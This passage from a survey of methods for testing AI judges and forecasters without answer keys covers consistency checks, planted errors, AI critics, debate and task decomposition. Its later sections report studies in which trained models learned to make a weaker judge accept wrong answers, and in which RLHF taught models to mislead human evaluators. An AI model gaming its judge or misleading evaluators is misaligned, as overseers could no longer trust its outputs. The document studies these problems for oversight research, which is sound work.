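A different measure, based on how much a forecast would vary by chance, had combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency and forecasting performance are related partly because stronger models are better at both. The models' error rates on MMLU, the general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those for arbitrage. The negation result on news questions is a reason not to rely on any single check.

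### Newer models pass the easy checks

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models on forecasts of next-day stock returns. Each model gave probabilities for 14 overlapping ranges, with a separate question for each range. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave the combined range 81.67%. At prices set by those probabilities, a trader could buy a bet paying a third of a dollar on each smaller range, sell a bet with the same payout on the combined range, and be sure of making about 1.1 cents.

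The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B also became significantly less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning.

The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably more consistent. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models questions that depend on a hidden fact. For example, suppose there is a 25.8% chance that a newspaper is careful. If it is careful, a factory has an 11.4% chance of closing, and if it is careless, a 37.4% chance. The overall chance of closing must then be:

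0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer with the value implied by its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Measured in log-odds, the gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 were two to five times as large. Yet all seven models nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible hidden facts added up to 1. Simple checks like this one and negation may therefore no longer separate good models from mediocre ones.

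Potash's questions had known answers, so he could also test whether contradictions reveal errors. Within every model, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two values that should be equal differ, their errors must add up to at least the difference. A developer with time to check only a few answers could sensibly start with those with the largest gaps.

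The developer can't tell from the gap which value to trust. On questions with large gaps, the value implied by a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

### Checks on judges

The same method works on judges, because some changes to what a judge reads have a known effect on the correct verdict:

| Change | What must hold if the judge is right |
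|---|---|
| Swap the order of two answers | The same answer wins |
| Reword an answer without changing its content or clarity | The verdict stays the same |
| Compare three answers in pairs | The preferences don't form a circle |
| Delete a necessary step from a proof | The mark doesn't rise |

Swapping the order of the two outputs gives an upper limit on a judge's accuracy, as disagreement between two judges does. If a judge must pick a winner and picks a different one after the swap on a share s of pairs, it can be right at most 1 − s/2 of the time, averaged over both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), this share ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek V3.1. If none of the pairs were truly tied, those judges were right at most 88% and 73.5% of the time, respectively.

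A judge can give the same verdict after two answers are swapped and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of answers with known correct choices. When the verdict stayed the same after the swap, the judges were right only 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict changed, the one given in the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

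Automated judges sometimes change their verdict when asked the same thing twice. To measure the effect of swapping the order of the answers, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*) take the share of verdicts that change after a swap and subtract the share that change on a plain repeat. The difference was at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024.

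Like the older judges, the newer ones changed verdicts when GPT-4 Turbo rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. So did a new type of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in such a tone lowered the typical accuracy of this type from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may not have been mistakes.

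Repeating a question is a much weaker check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B was one of the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, so it was largely repeating the same mistake.

Preferences form a circle when a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the answers can be ranked by quality, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such circles with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, generally more often when the compared models were close in quality. It found more with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to *ELSPR* (2025), an earlier attempt to fix the problem with six prompts helped only a little.

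The absence of circular verdicts, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, is weak evidence that a judge is good. A judge that chose at random between the two answers in each pair would avoid a circle in 75% of sets of three answers, since only two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are circular. A judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a circle.

### An example with unchecked proofs

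Suppose a judge marks 200 long proofs out of 10, and no expert has checked any of them. The developer deletes one necessary step from each proof and has the judge mark the shortened version in a separate conversation. For one proof, the mark rises from 6 to 7. Let t be the correct mark for the full proof and t′ the correct mark for the shortened one. Nobody knows either, but t′ can't be higher than t, so the judge's two errors must add up to at least 1 point:

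|6 − t| + |7 − t′| ≥ 1

Suppose the mark rises for 40 of the 200 proofs, by an average of 1.5 points. Then at least 40 of the judge's 400 marks are wrong, and its errors total at least 60 points, or 0.15 points per mark. The real errors could be far larger, because the developer would see the same rises if the judge had also given every proof 3 undeserved points.

Some of the rises may come from random variation in the judge's marks. These are still errors, but the developer could reduce them by averaging several marks for each version. Marking the unchanged proofs twice would show how much variation to expect.

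The example also works only if the deleted step is correct and the proof needs it. If the step contains a mistake, a marking scheme that penalizes false statements more than gaps could fairly give the shortened proof a higher mark. If the step is a false start, the proof doesn't need it. An automatic grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) took off marks for false starts that the writer had later replaced with a correct proof, so deleting one could raise the mark and make it more accurate.

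A single set of marks can contain a contradiction too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a grader rejected a proof's opening definition as wrong but gave partial credit for later steps that, by its own account, relied on that definition. Whether this is an error depends on the marking scheme, since some exams give credit for sound reasoning from a wrong start.

Valid checks are hard to write because the right relation depends on what the judge is scoring. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) used Claude Opus 5 to design checks for five kinds of judge and GPT-5.2 to reject unsuitable ones. Of the 77 groups of tests that remained, 31 exposed at least one fault. For judges that decide whether a summary is faithful to its source, ranking 11 models by the share of tests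 passed gave an order similar to the one from human labels, with a correlation of 0.85. With a fixed library of checks, the correlation was only 0.10. The paper made this comparison for only one kind of judge, so pass rates may not be as informative for others.

### Passing the checks without being right

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but perfectly consistent.

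Some checks are also almost impossible to fail. If three events each have a probability of 60%, the rules of probability require only that the chance of all three happening be at least 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, which is true of any probability. In *JevBench* (2026), the lower limit for this kind of check was zero or less in 84% of tests, so high scores on it meant little. Before relying on a pass rate, a developer should work out how often a guessing model would pass.

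Measured consistency also depends on whether a tester asks the questions together or separately. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in a single prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency almost disappeared, because the model could see all the questions and make its answers fit together. This may be a good way to get forecasts, but it doesn't show how consistent the model is when users ask the questions separately.

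Consistency checks are also subject to Goodhart's law. Fluri and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4's negation results by telling it to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five sets of questions, so both could be due to chance, but the improvement showed no sign of carrying over to the other checks. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same prompt also increased paraphrase violations but reduced violations of Bayes' rule.

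Paleka and colleagues had a similar result when they corrected forecasts automatically. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its forecasts with the consistent probabilities that an arbitrage trader would choose. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write new checks that it expects the model to fail, which would make it harder for a model to pass by learning a fixed set.

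Removing contradictions can improve accuracy, especially if the method also uses the reasoning behind each forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system that could search the news. Adjusting the numbers until they were perfectly consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A language model without special training also made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but it worsened the Brier score by 4.0%. The best method trained a small model to revise related forecasts using the written reasoning behind them. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, but without the written reasoning it improved the Brier score by only 2.7%.

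That small model learned partly from the real outcomes of past questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a model trained on outcomes and rewarded only for accurate forecasts also became more consistent, with fewer arbitrage violations. In these experiments, improving accuracy improved consistency more reliably than the reverse, but a developer can reward accuracy only where the outcomes are known.

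## Testing judges on planted errors and on questions with known answers

A developer who can't label the hardest outputs can still prepare cases where the right verdict is certain. One way is to take work that seems sound, deliberately add a flaw, called a *planted error*, and check whether the judge detects it. The developer also measures how often the judge reports flaws in work that has none. Deleting a step from a proof, as in the previous section, plants an error too, but that test only checked that the mark didn't rise.

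### Damaging good work on purpose

Software engineers have long checked their tests by making a small change to a working program, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and seeing whether any test fails. This technique, called *mutation testing*, also suits tasks without an answer key. Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, applied it to judges of class diagrams, which software designers draw to show the concepts a system must handle (such as patients and doctors), their properties and the relations between them. Many different diagrams can fit the same written description, but removing the patient concept from a diagram of a hospital booking system almost certainly makes it worse.

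The test works as follows:

1. The researchers start with 50 diagrams and their written descriptions. Experts had prepared 45 of these, and the researchers drew five simple ones.
2. A program makes damaged copies of each diagram, with one flaw in each copy, and records the flaw in a few words ("the class Library is missing"). There are 11 kinds of flaw. For six of them, a language model invents the unwanted material so that it looks realistic.
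3. The judge reads a damaged diagram with the original description and lists the problems it sees.
4. A second program compares the judge's list with the recorded flaw. If any item is close enough in meaning, the flaw counts as found.

This produced 547 damaged diagrams. The researchers tested six judges, made from three models with two prompts each, which together found 82.4% of the flaws. The rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw:

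| Change to the diagram | Concept | Property | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one | 72.6% | 62.3% | 72.8% |
| Reverse one | – | – | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible one that the description doesn't support | 76.5% | 77.2% | – |
| Add a technical detail that doesn't belong | 86.6% | 92.6% | – |
| Add an unrelated one | 95.8% | 97.8% | 77.5% |

The judges were worst at noticing missing content. The average would have been higher if the researchers had planted more unrelated material and lower if they had deleted more, so the 82.4% average reflects the mix of flaws as much as the judges' ability.

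The program in step 4 also makes mistakes. The researchers checked it by hand on 209 judgments from one of the models. About 86% of the detections it counted were real, and it recognised 95% of the real ones. If those rates held for all six judges, the true detection rate would be closer to 75%.

A judge can find nearly every planted flaw by reporting problems everywhere, so the researchers also ran the judges on ten undamaged diagrams and had annotators decide which of the 428 reported problems were valid. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex had found almost the same share of planted flaws (86.6% and 87.1%), but only 35.5% of the problems GPT-5 mini reported in undamaged diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% of those Codex reported.

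Codex's 63.7% also means that the "sound" diagrams contained many real problems. Counting every complaint about an undamaged diagram as a false alarm would have penalised the best judge for finding them. Someone has to check those complaints, which is hard even for diagrams that people can read. The annotators gave the same label to only 65% of the complaints before resolving their disagreements. For long proofs, a developer would need to start with proofs that have been checked more reliably than by a quick reading, for example by a proof checker.

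### Rare flaws and false alarms

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are flawed, and a judge catches 95% of the flawed ones but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are flawed and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound outputs. Only 95 of its 590 flags, about 16%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of outputs is flawed, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate:

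share of flags that are correct = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

(In the notation used earlier for judge bias, d is q and f is 1 − p.) Perfect detection would raise the share of flags that are right to only 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 66%. If half of the outputs were flawed, 95% of the original judge's flags would be right. A test with planted errors can estimate d and f, but not π, because the tester decides how many outputs to damage.

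MagicSchool, which makes AI products that millions of teachers use, had this problem with the judges that monitor its products for failures such as false claims or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that a second model re-examined 140,000 failures the judges had flagged over six months and couldn't corroborate 94% of them. When a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could be sure that only the judge had changed.

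The team made three changes to 21 judges. It chose a model for each judge separately. It rewrote many of the rubrics so that judges would flag only clear failures. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, for example, a judge could flag a reply for containing three phrases of praise, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. For most judges, the team also ran the same model up to five times on each output and flagged the output only if every run failed it.

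Two sets of artificial cases guided these changes. One contained 2,482 varied cases, mostly without failures, and showed how often the judges raised flags. The other contained 570 egregious failures, which people had checked individually, and was used to make sure the judges didn't become too lenient.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 varied cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
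| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Share of egregious failures caught, by judge | 73.3% to 100% | 100% |

False flags fell by 99%, a large improvement for the people who read the flags. Correct flags rose, so the old settings must have missed at least 19 failures that the new ones caught. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to test them. The team also checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand.

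The perfect score on egregious failures is weak evidence, because some judges had only 12 such cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. More importantly, severe cases can't be used to measure how much a unanimity rule lowers detection. If one run catches 95% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, three independent runs would unanimously flag about 0.01% of the sound outputs but only 86% of the flawed ones. (Runs of the same model aren't independent, so both changes would be smaller in practice.) The rule doesn't lower detection of failures so blatant that every run flags them, and the team's set contained only blatant failures. Rohlfs and colleagues say that they didn't measure detection of moderate or borderline failures, and that their unanimity rule would be wrong for a system that has to block harmful content immediately.

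### Hard questions with objective answers

Planted errors are artificial, but a developer can collect natural ones by giving a model questions with known answers and keeping its failed attempts. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a test for judges this way in *JudgeBench*. They had GPT-4o answer difficult exam, logic, maths and programming questions several times each, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Each of the benchmark's 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

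Both answers come from the same model, so their style is much the same and a judge can't simply choose the style it prefers. Nor can it rely on one answer coming from an obviously weaker model. Tan and colleagues also removed answers that an automatic checker had failed only for their formatting. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, and one that picked an answer at random and kept that choice in both orders would score 50%.

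GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing when it judged these pairs, but it dates from 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at this kind of question, so GPT-4o's score doesn't predict theirs. The pairs are hard mainly for a judge that can't reliably solve the problems itself. A judge that can will pick the answer that matches its own solution, so the benchmark tests solving as well as judging. To keep such a test difficult, developers have to rebuild it with harder questions and a newer model's mistakes, which they can do only while someone still knows the correct answers.

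A judge can also fall behind the models it scores. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues trained nine judges, using three small models and three training methods, to pick the right answer from pairs like those in JudgeBench. The training answers to competition maths problems came from older models that were right 17% to 26% of the time. They then tested the judges on answers from mostly newer models, which were right 42% to 50% of the time.

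All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The drop seems to come largely from unfamiliarity with those answers rather than their difficulty. Training the judges on the stronger models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine then did better on them than on the older models' answers. The retrained judges were still about as good on the older answers as judges trained specifically on them, so updating a judge has little downside beyond the need for new labels.

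Judges nearly always did worse on questions that weren't in their training data than on new answers to familiar questions, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. Outputs that no one can label are likely to differ from the labelled ones in both their questions and their answers, since they come from the strongest models and concern unsolved problems. These judges were small models. Large general-purpose models may have smaller drops, but a developer would have to measure that.

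### When the answer key is expert opinion

Research proposals have no answer key until someone carries them out, so *TASTE*, the benchmark of AI safety proposals described in the first section, uses one researcher's preference as the label for each pair of proposals. It contains 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues compared these labels with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label, which gave the 77% agreement mentioned in the first section. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels.

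Even that 60% could be partly luck. If 19 models had each flipped a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and rose similarly when it scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing. The other 18 models scored as low as 41%, and none was clearly better or worse than chance. With so few pairs, a guessing model could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so a score a little below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model's taste is the opposite of the experts'. Several of these models, including Claude Opus 5, came out after Fable 5, so newer models weren't reliably better at this task.

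Some of the models' errors have an identifiable cause. The proposals answered prompts about research problems, and models gave a lot of weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, even though the rubric told judges not to. When two proposals answered the same prompt, 42% of the models' justifications relied mainly on the prompt, and removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Giving models examples of the researchers' preferences sometimes helped, but the models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

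A high score would be harder to interpret. Suppose the labels and the other researchers' preferences are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Their 77% agreement then implies that each is right about 87% of the time, by the formula used earlier to estimate judges' accuracy from their agreement. A perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels, and a judge that matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. Shared mistakes would make the 87% estimate too high, as with panels of judges, and some are likely because all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field.

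In the recorded discussions, about a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work, and talking can fix many of those. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which only an experiment could settle. A further 21% came from different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Evidence about the proposals would not settle these last disagreements, and a model that matches the labels in those cases has learned this group's priorities.

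The researchers also had little time. They spent 150 minutes on 15 proposals, or about ten minutes each, including discussion. A reader of Baig and colleagues' post about the benchmark pointed this out and argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Longer reviews might well produce better labels, but those labels would still be opinions, because nobody has done the proposed work.

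Results look very different when experiments supply the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same result, although the margin of error was wide (1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). Designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between written proposals, so the two benchmarks don't contradict each other. But a low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model is a poor researcher, because the expert preferences behind that score may be a poor guide to what would work.

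### From cases with labels to cases without

All of these tests support the same kind of inference. If a judge finds 90% of the errors in cases we can check, it probably finds about 90% in cases we can't. This works only if the errors in both sets of cases are about equally easy to find.

Planted errors may well be easier to detect than natural ones. Suppose a tester takes a correct proof and changes "at most" to "at least" in line 40. The later lines still rely on the original statement, so a judge can find the error by noticing the mismatch. When a model makes the same mistake itself, it usually continues from the wrong statement, so the later lines are consistent with it. Natural errors are also ones the model didn't catch in whatever checking it did as it wrote. If training rewarded outputs that a similar judge accepted, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that such judges miss.

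The other danger is that judges may miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant. If Delcourt and colleagues had planted only unrelated concepts and properties, they would have reported a detection rate of about 97% and not known that the same judges missed more than a third of deleted properties. They avoided this because people who know class diagrams can list the usual ways to get one wrong. Nobody has such a list for mathematics or research that goes beyond what people have done, and a more capable model may make new kinds of mistakes instead of the familiar ones.

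The test is therefore more useful for rejecting judges than for approving them. A judge that misses obvious planted errors will probably miss subtle natural ones too, but catching every obvious error doesn't show that a judge will catch the subtle ones.

The best reply to these objections is to measure how detection falls as errors get harder to spot, and to extrapolate a short way from there. *EduPanel* (2026) provides such data, though for human judges. Experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 55% of the ratings wrong by 4 points, 41% of those wrong by 3 and 29% of those wrong by 2. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

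Nobody tested the experts on 1-point errors, but their detection rate can be extrapolated from the results for larger errors. The method would have worked one step earlier, since a straight line through the first two figures predicts 27% for 2-point errors, close to the actual 29%. Extending the trend to 1-point errors gives about 16%, or 19% with a curve that can't fall below zero. Either way, the experts would catch few 1-point errors, at a rate not much above their false-alarm rate.

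Two problems limit this kind of extrapolation. A judge's performance may drop suddenly, and a trend measured before the drop does not predict it. The developer also has to know how hard the untested errors are. In the video ratings, the size of the error is a natural measure of difficulty. For proofs, a developer could use the time a specialist needs to find each planted error, but nobody can time a specialist on an error that no specialist has found. The length of a proof or the number of unfamiliar techniques in it is only a rough substitute.

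Errors also differ in kind, and a new kind may not fit on the difficulty scale at all. A developer can get some idea of that risk by withholding one kind of planted error while choosing the judge's model and prompt, then testing the judge on it, and repeating this for each kind. If detection of the withheld kind is usually 20 points lower, the developer should expect at least that large a drop on errors nobody has imagined. A judge that caught 80% of the errors a specialist needs an hour to find might then be worth using on slightly harder proofs, with a lower detection rate assumed, but that result would be very weak evidence about whether it could catch an error that would take the specialist a year to find.

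## People judging with the help of AI critics and debaters

A specialist who would need a year to find an error in a proof might confirm it in ten minutes if someone pointed to the right line. If an AI model can point to such errors, people may be able to supply trusted labels for outputs they could not assess alone. Researchers call this aim *scalable oversight*. An AI critic can name flaws for a person to confirm, two models can argue opposite sides before a person, or a developer can split a large task into parts that people can check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states the key assumption that evaluating the assistance is easier than evaluating the original output.

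### Critics that name specific flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example from their data, a story seems to be about a medieval king until the last line names him as Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game. A reader can confirm this from the story's last line. People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques from a model. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with critiques also found the intended flaws 50% more often.

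In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied AI critics of computer code rather than summaries. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and check that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

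In those tests, someone had already inserted or noticed each bug, so the tests can't show whether a critic finds errors that people would have missed. Better evidence comes from ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", where CriticGPT found hundreds of errors, mostly in tasks other than programming. But people still had to recognise each error once they saw it.

### Invented flaws and missed flaws

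Critics also report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to include more real bugs but also more invented ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their critiques were more thorough than those written by people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. But reviewers can only delete an invented bug if they can tell it isn't real. The researchers inserted known bugs partly because programmers may struggle to check an obscure claim about unaltered code.

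Flaws that the critic misses are harder to deal with, because there is no comment to check. A critic that shares the blind spots of the model under test will overlook the same errors. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write and to criticise, so the critic had the same knowledge as the writer. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault, which is encouraging. But models could also recognise flaws that they didn't mention in their criticism, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closes as models grow. A critic from another developer may help a little, though leading models share many of their errors, as the section on panels described.

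The review process can hide these misses. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, people reviewed only records in which a judge had flagged at least one error. Reviewing the others would have meant doing the whole evaluation themselves. Like NIST's checks on reported cheating, this kind of review can't reveal errors in records that no judge flagged.

A critic can therefore help people label outputs as bad much more easily than as good. Once a mathematician confirms an error in a proof, that proof has a trusted label, but a proof in which nobody has found an error remains unlabeled. In the earlier example, experts could check only 7,000 of 10,000 proofs, so the true score could be from 63% to 93%. If a critic helped them confirm errors in 600 of the other 3,000, the upper limit would fall to 87%, but the lower limit would stay at 63%.

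### Debates in front of a person

In a debate, two models, often copies of the same one, defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Suppose they disagree about the result of a calculation 1,024 lines long. The model defending the result states the value it claims at line 512. If its opponent disputes that value, the error must be in the first half; otherwise, it must be in the second. They repeat this on the half in dispute, and after ten rounds only one line remains, which a person can check.

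Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and proved a much more general result, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both sides play optimally, a judge who can only do quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if solving them would take impractically long. Real debaters don't play optimally, and most arguments don't divide into steps as neatly as a calculation does. A dishonest debater may also give a long argument with a flaw that its opponent can't locate, which newer versions of the theory are meant to address.

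People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for this by setting limits on how often a check accepts a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. If these limits are 50% and 10%, a false claim passes one round at most 60% of the time and ten independent rounds less than 1% of the time. However, someone who misunderstands a concept will probably make the same mistake in every round.

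The first strong results with language models came from reading tasks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges did so 76% and 48% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, so persuasiveness seems to have helped the debater arguing for the right answer more. But the debaters could quote a text that the judges lacked, which is a different advantage from understanding a text better.

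Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate did better on every task than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy was easy to beat in that comparison because the consultant was assigned the right or wrong answer at random. When the judge already had all the information, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer alone.

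The newest human study does not use a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose the true statement from a pair, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but stayed at about 49% with consultancy.

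The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who guessed again would also have improved on average. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 people, which is too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than chance. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right more often, 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the group. Even their verdicts would be a poor standard for validating an automated judge, because a quarter of them were wrong.

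Debaters can also win people over with style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong early claim. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

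That figure may overstate the danger. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged. In a live debate, the opponent could have pointed out the fallacy. Even so, the result shows that an opponent doesn't by itself protect people from rhetoric.

### What the judge has to do

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on coding and logic problems with five pairs of AI models, each consisting of a stronger model and a weaker judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another copy agreed or disagreed with it. For three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the proposer. Debate made no difference for the other two.

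In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when given a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, and a developer can test both conditions on problems with known answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a developer may not need to run a full debate.

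A judge is less likely to stay accurate when a model is trained on its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to make it accept wrong answers. When the model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

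Training rewarded the critic for persuading the judge, however, and at first it won almost every time by writing long critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without a limit like this.

### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a 300-page proof may still be able to check one lemma. With task decomposition, a developer splits the work until people can check each part, then combines their verdicts. If some parts are still too hard, models trained on human verdicts on easier tasks can help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one such proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which reward models provide feedback to other models and each generation helps train a more capable one.

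Small error rates add up over many parts. If a proof has 100 parts and the checkers wrongly reject 1% of sound parts, a completely correct proof has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A second check of the rejected parts would remove many of these false alarms with little extra work, but it wouldn't find any errors in the parts the checkers accepted.

Someone also has to check the split. A proof can fail even if every lemma is correct, for example because no lemma covers one of the cases. A mathematician can often verify that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but many tasks have no rule for combining verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole. A research proposal can have an original question, a sound method and a realistic budget and still not be worth carrying out.

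### Models trained on human approval

These methods all rely on a person's judgment at some point, and training models on human approval may make that judgment worse. The main experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, introduced in the first section. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

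The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics to evaluate outputs from before and after the training, without AI help. They allowed three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved of them more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
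|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
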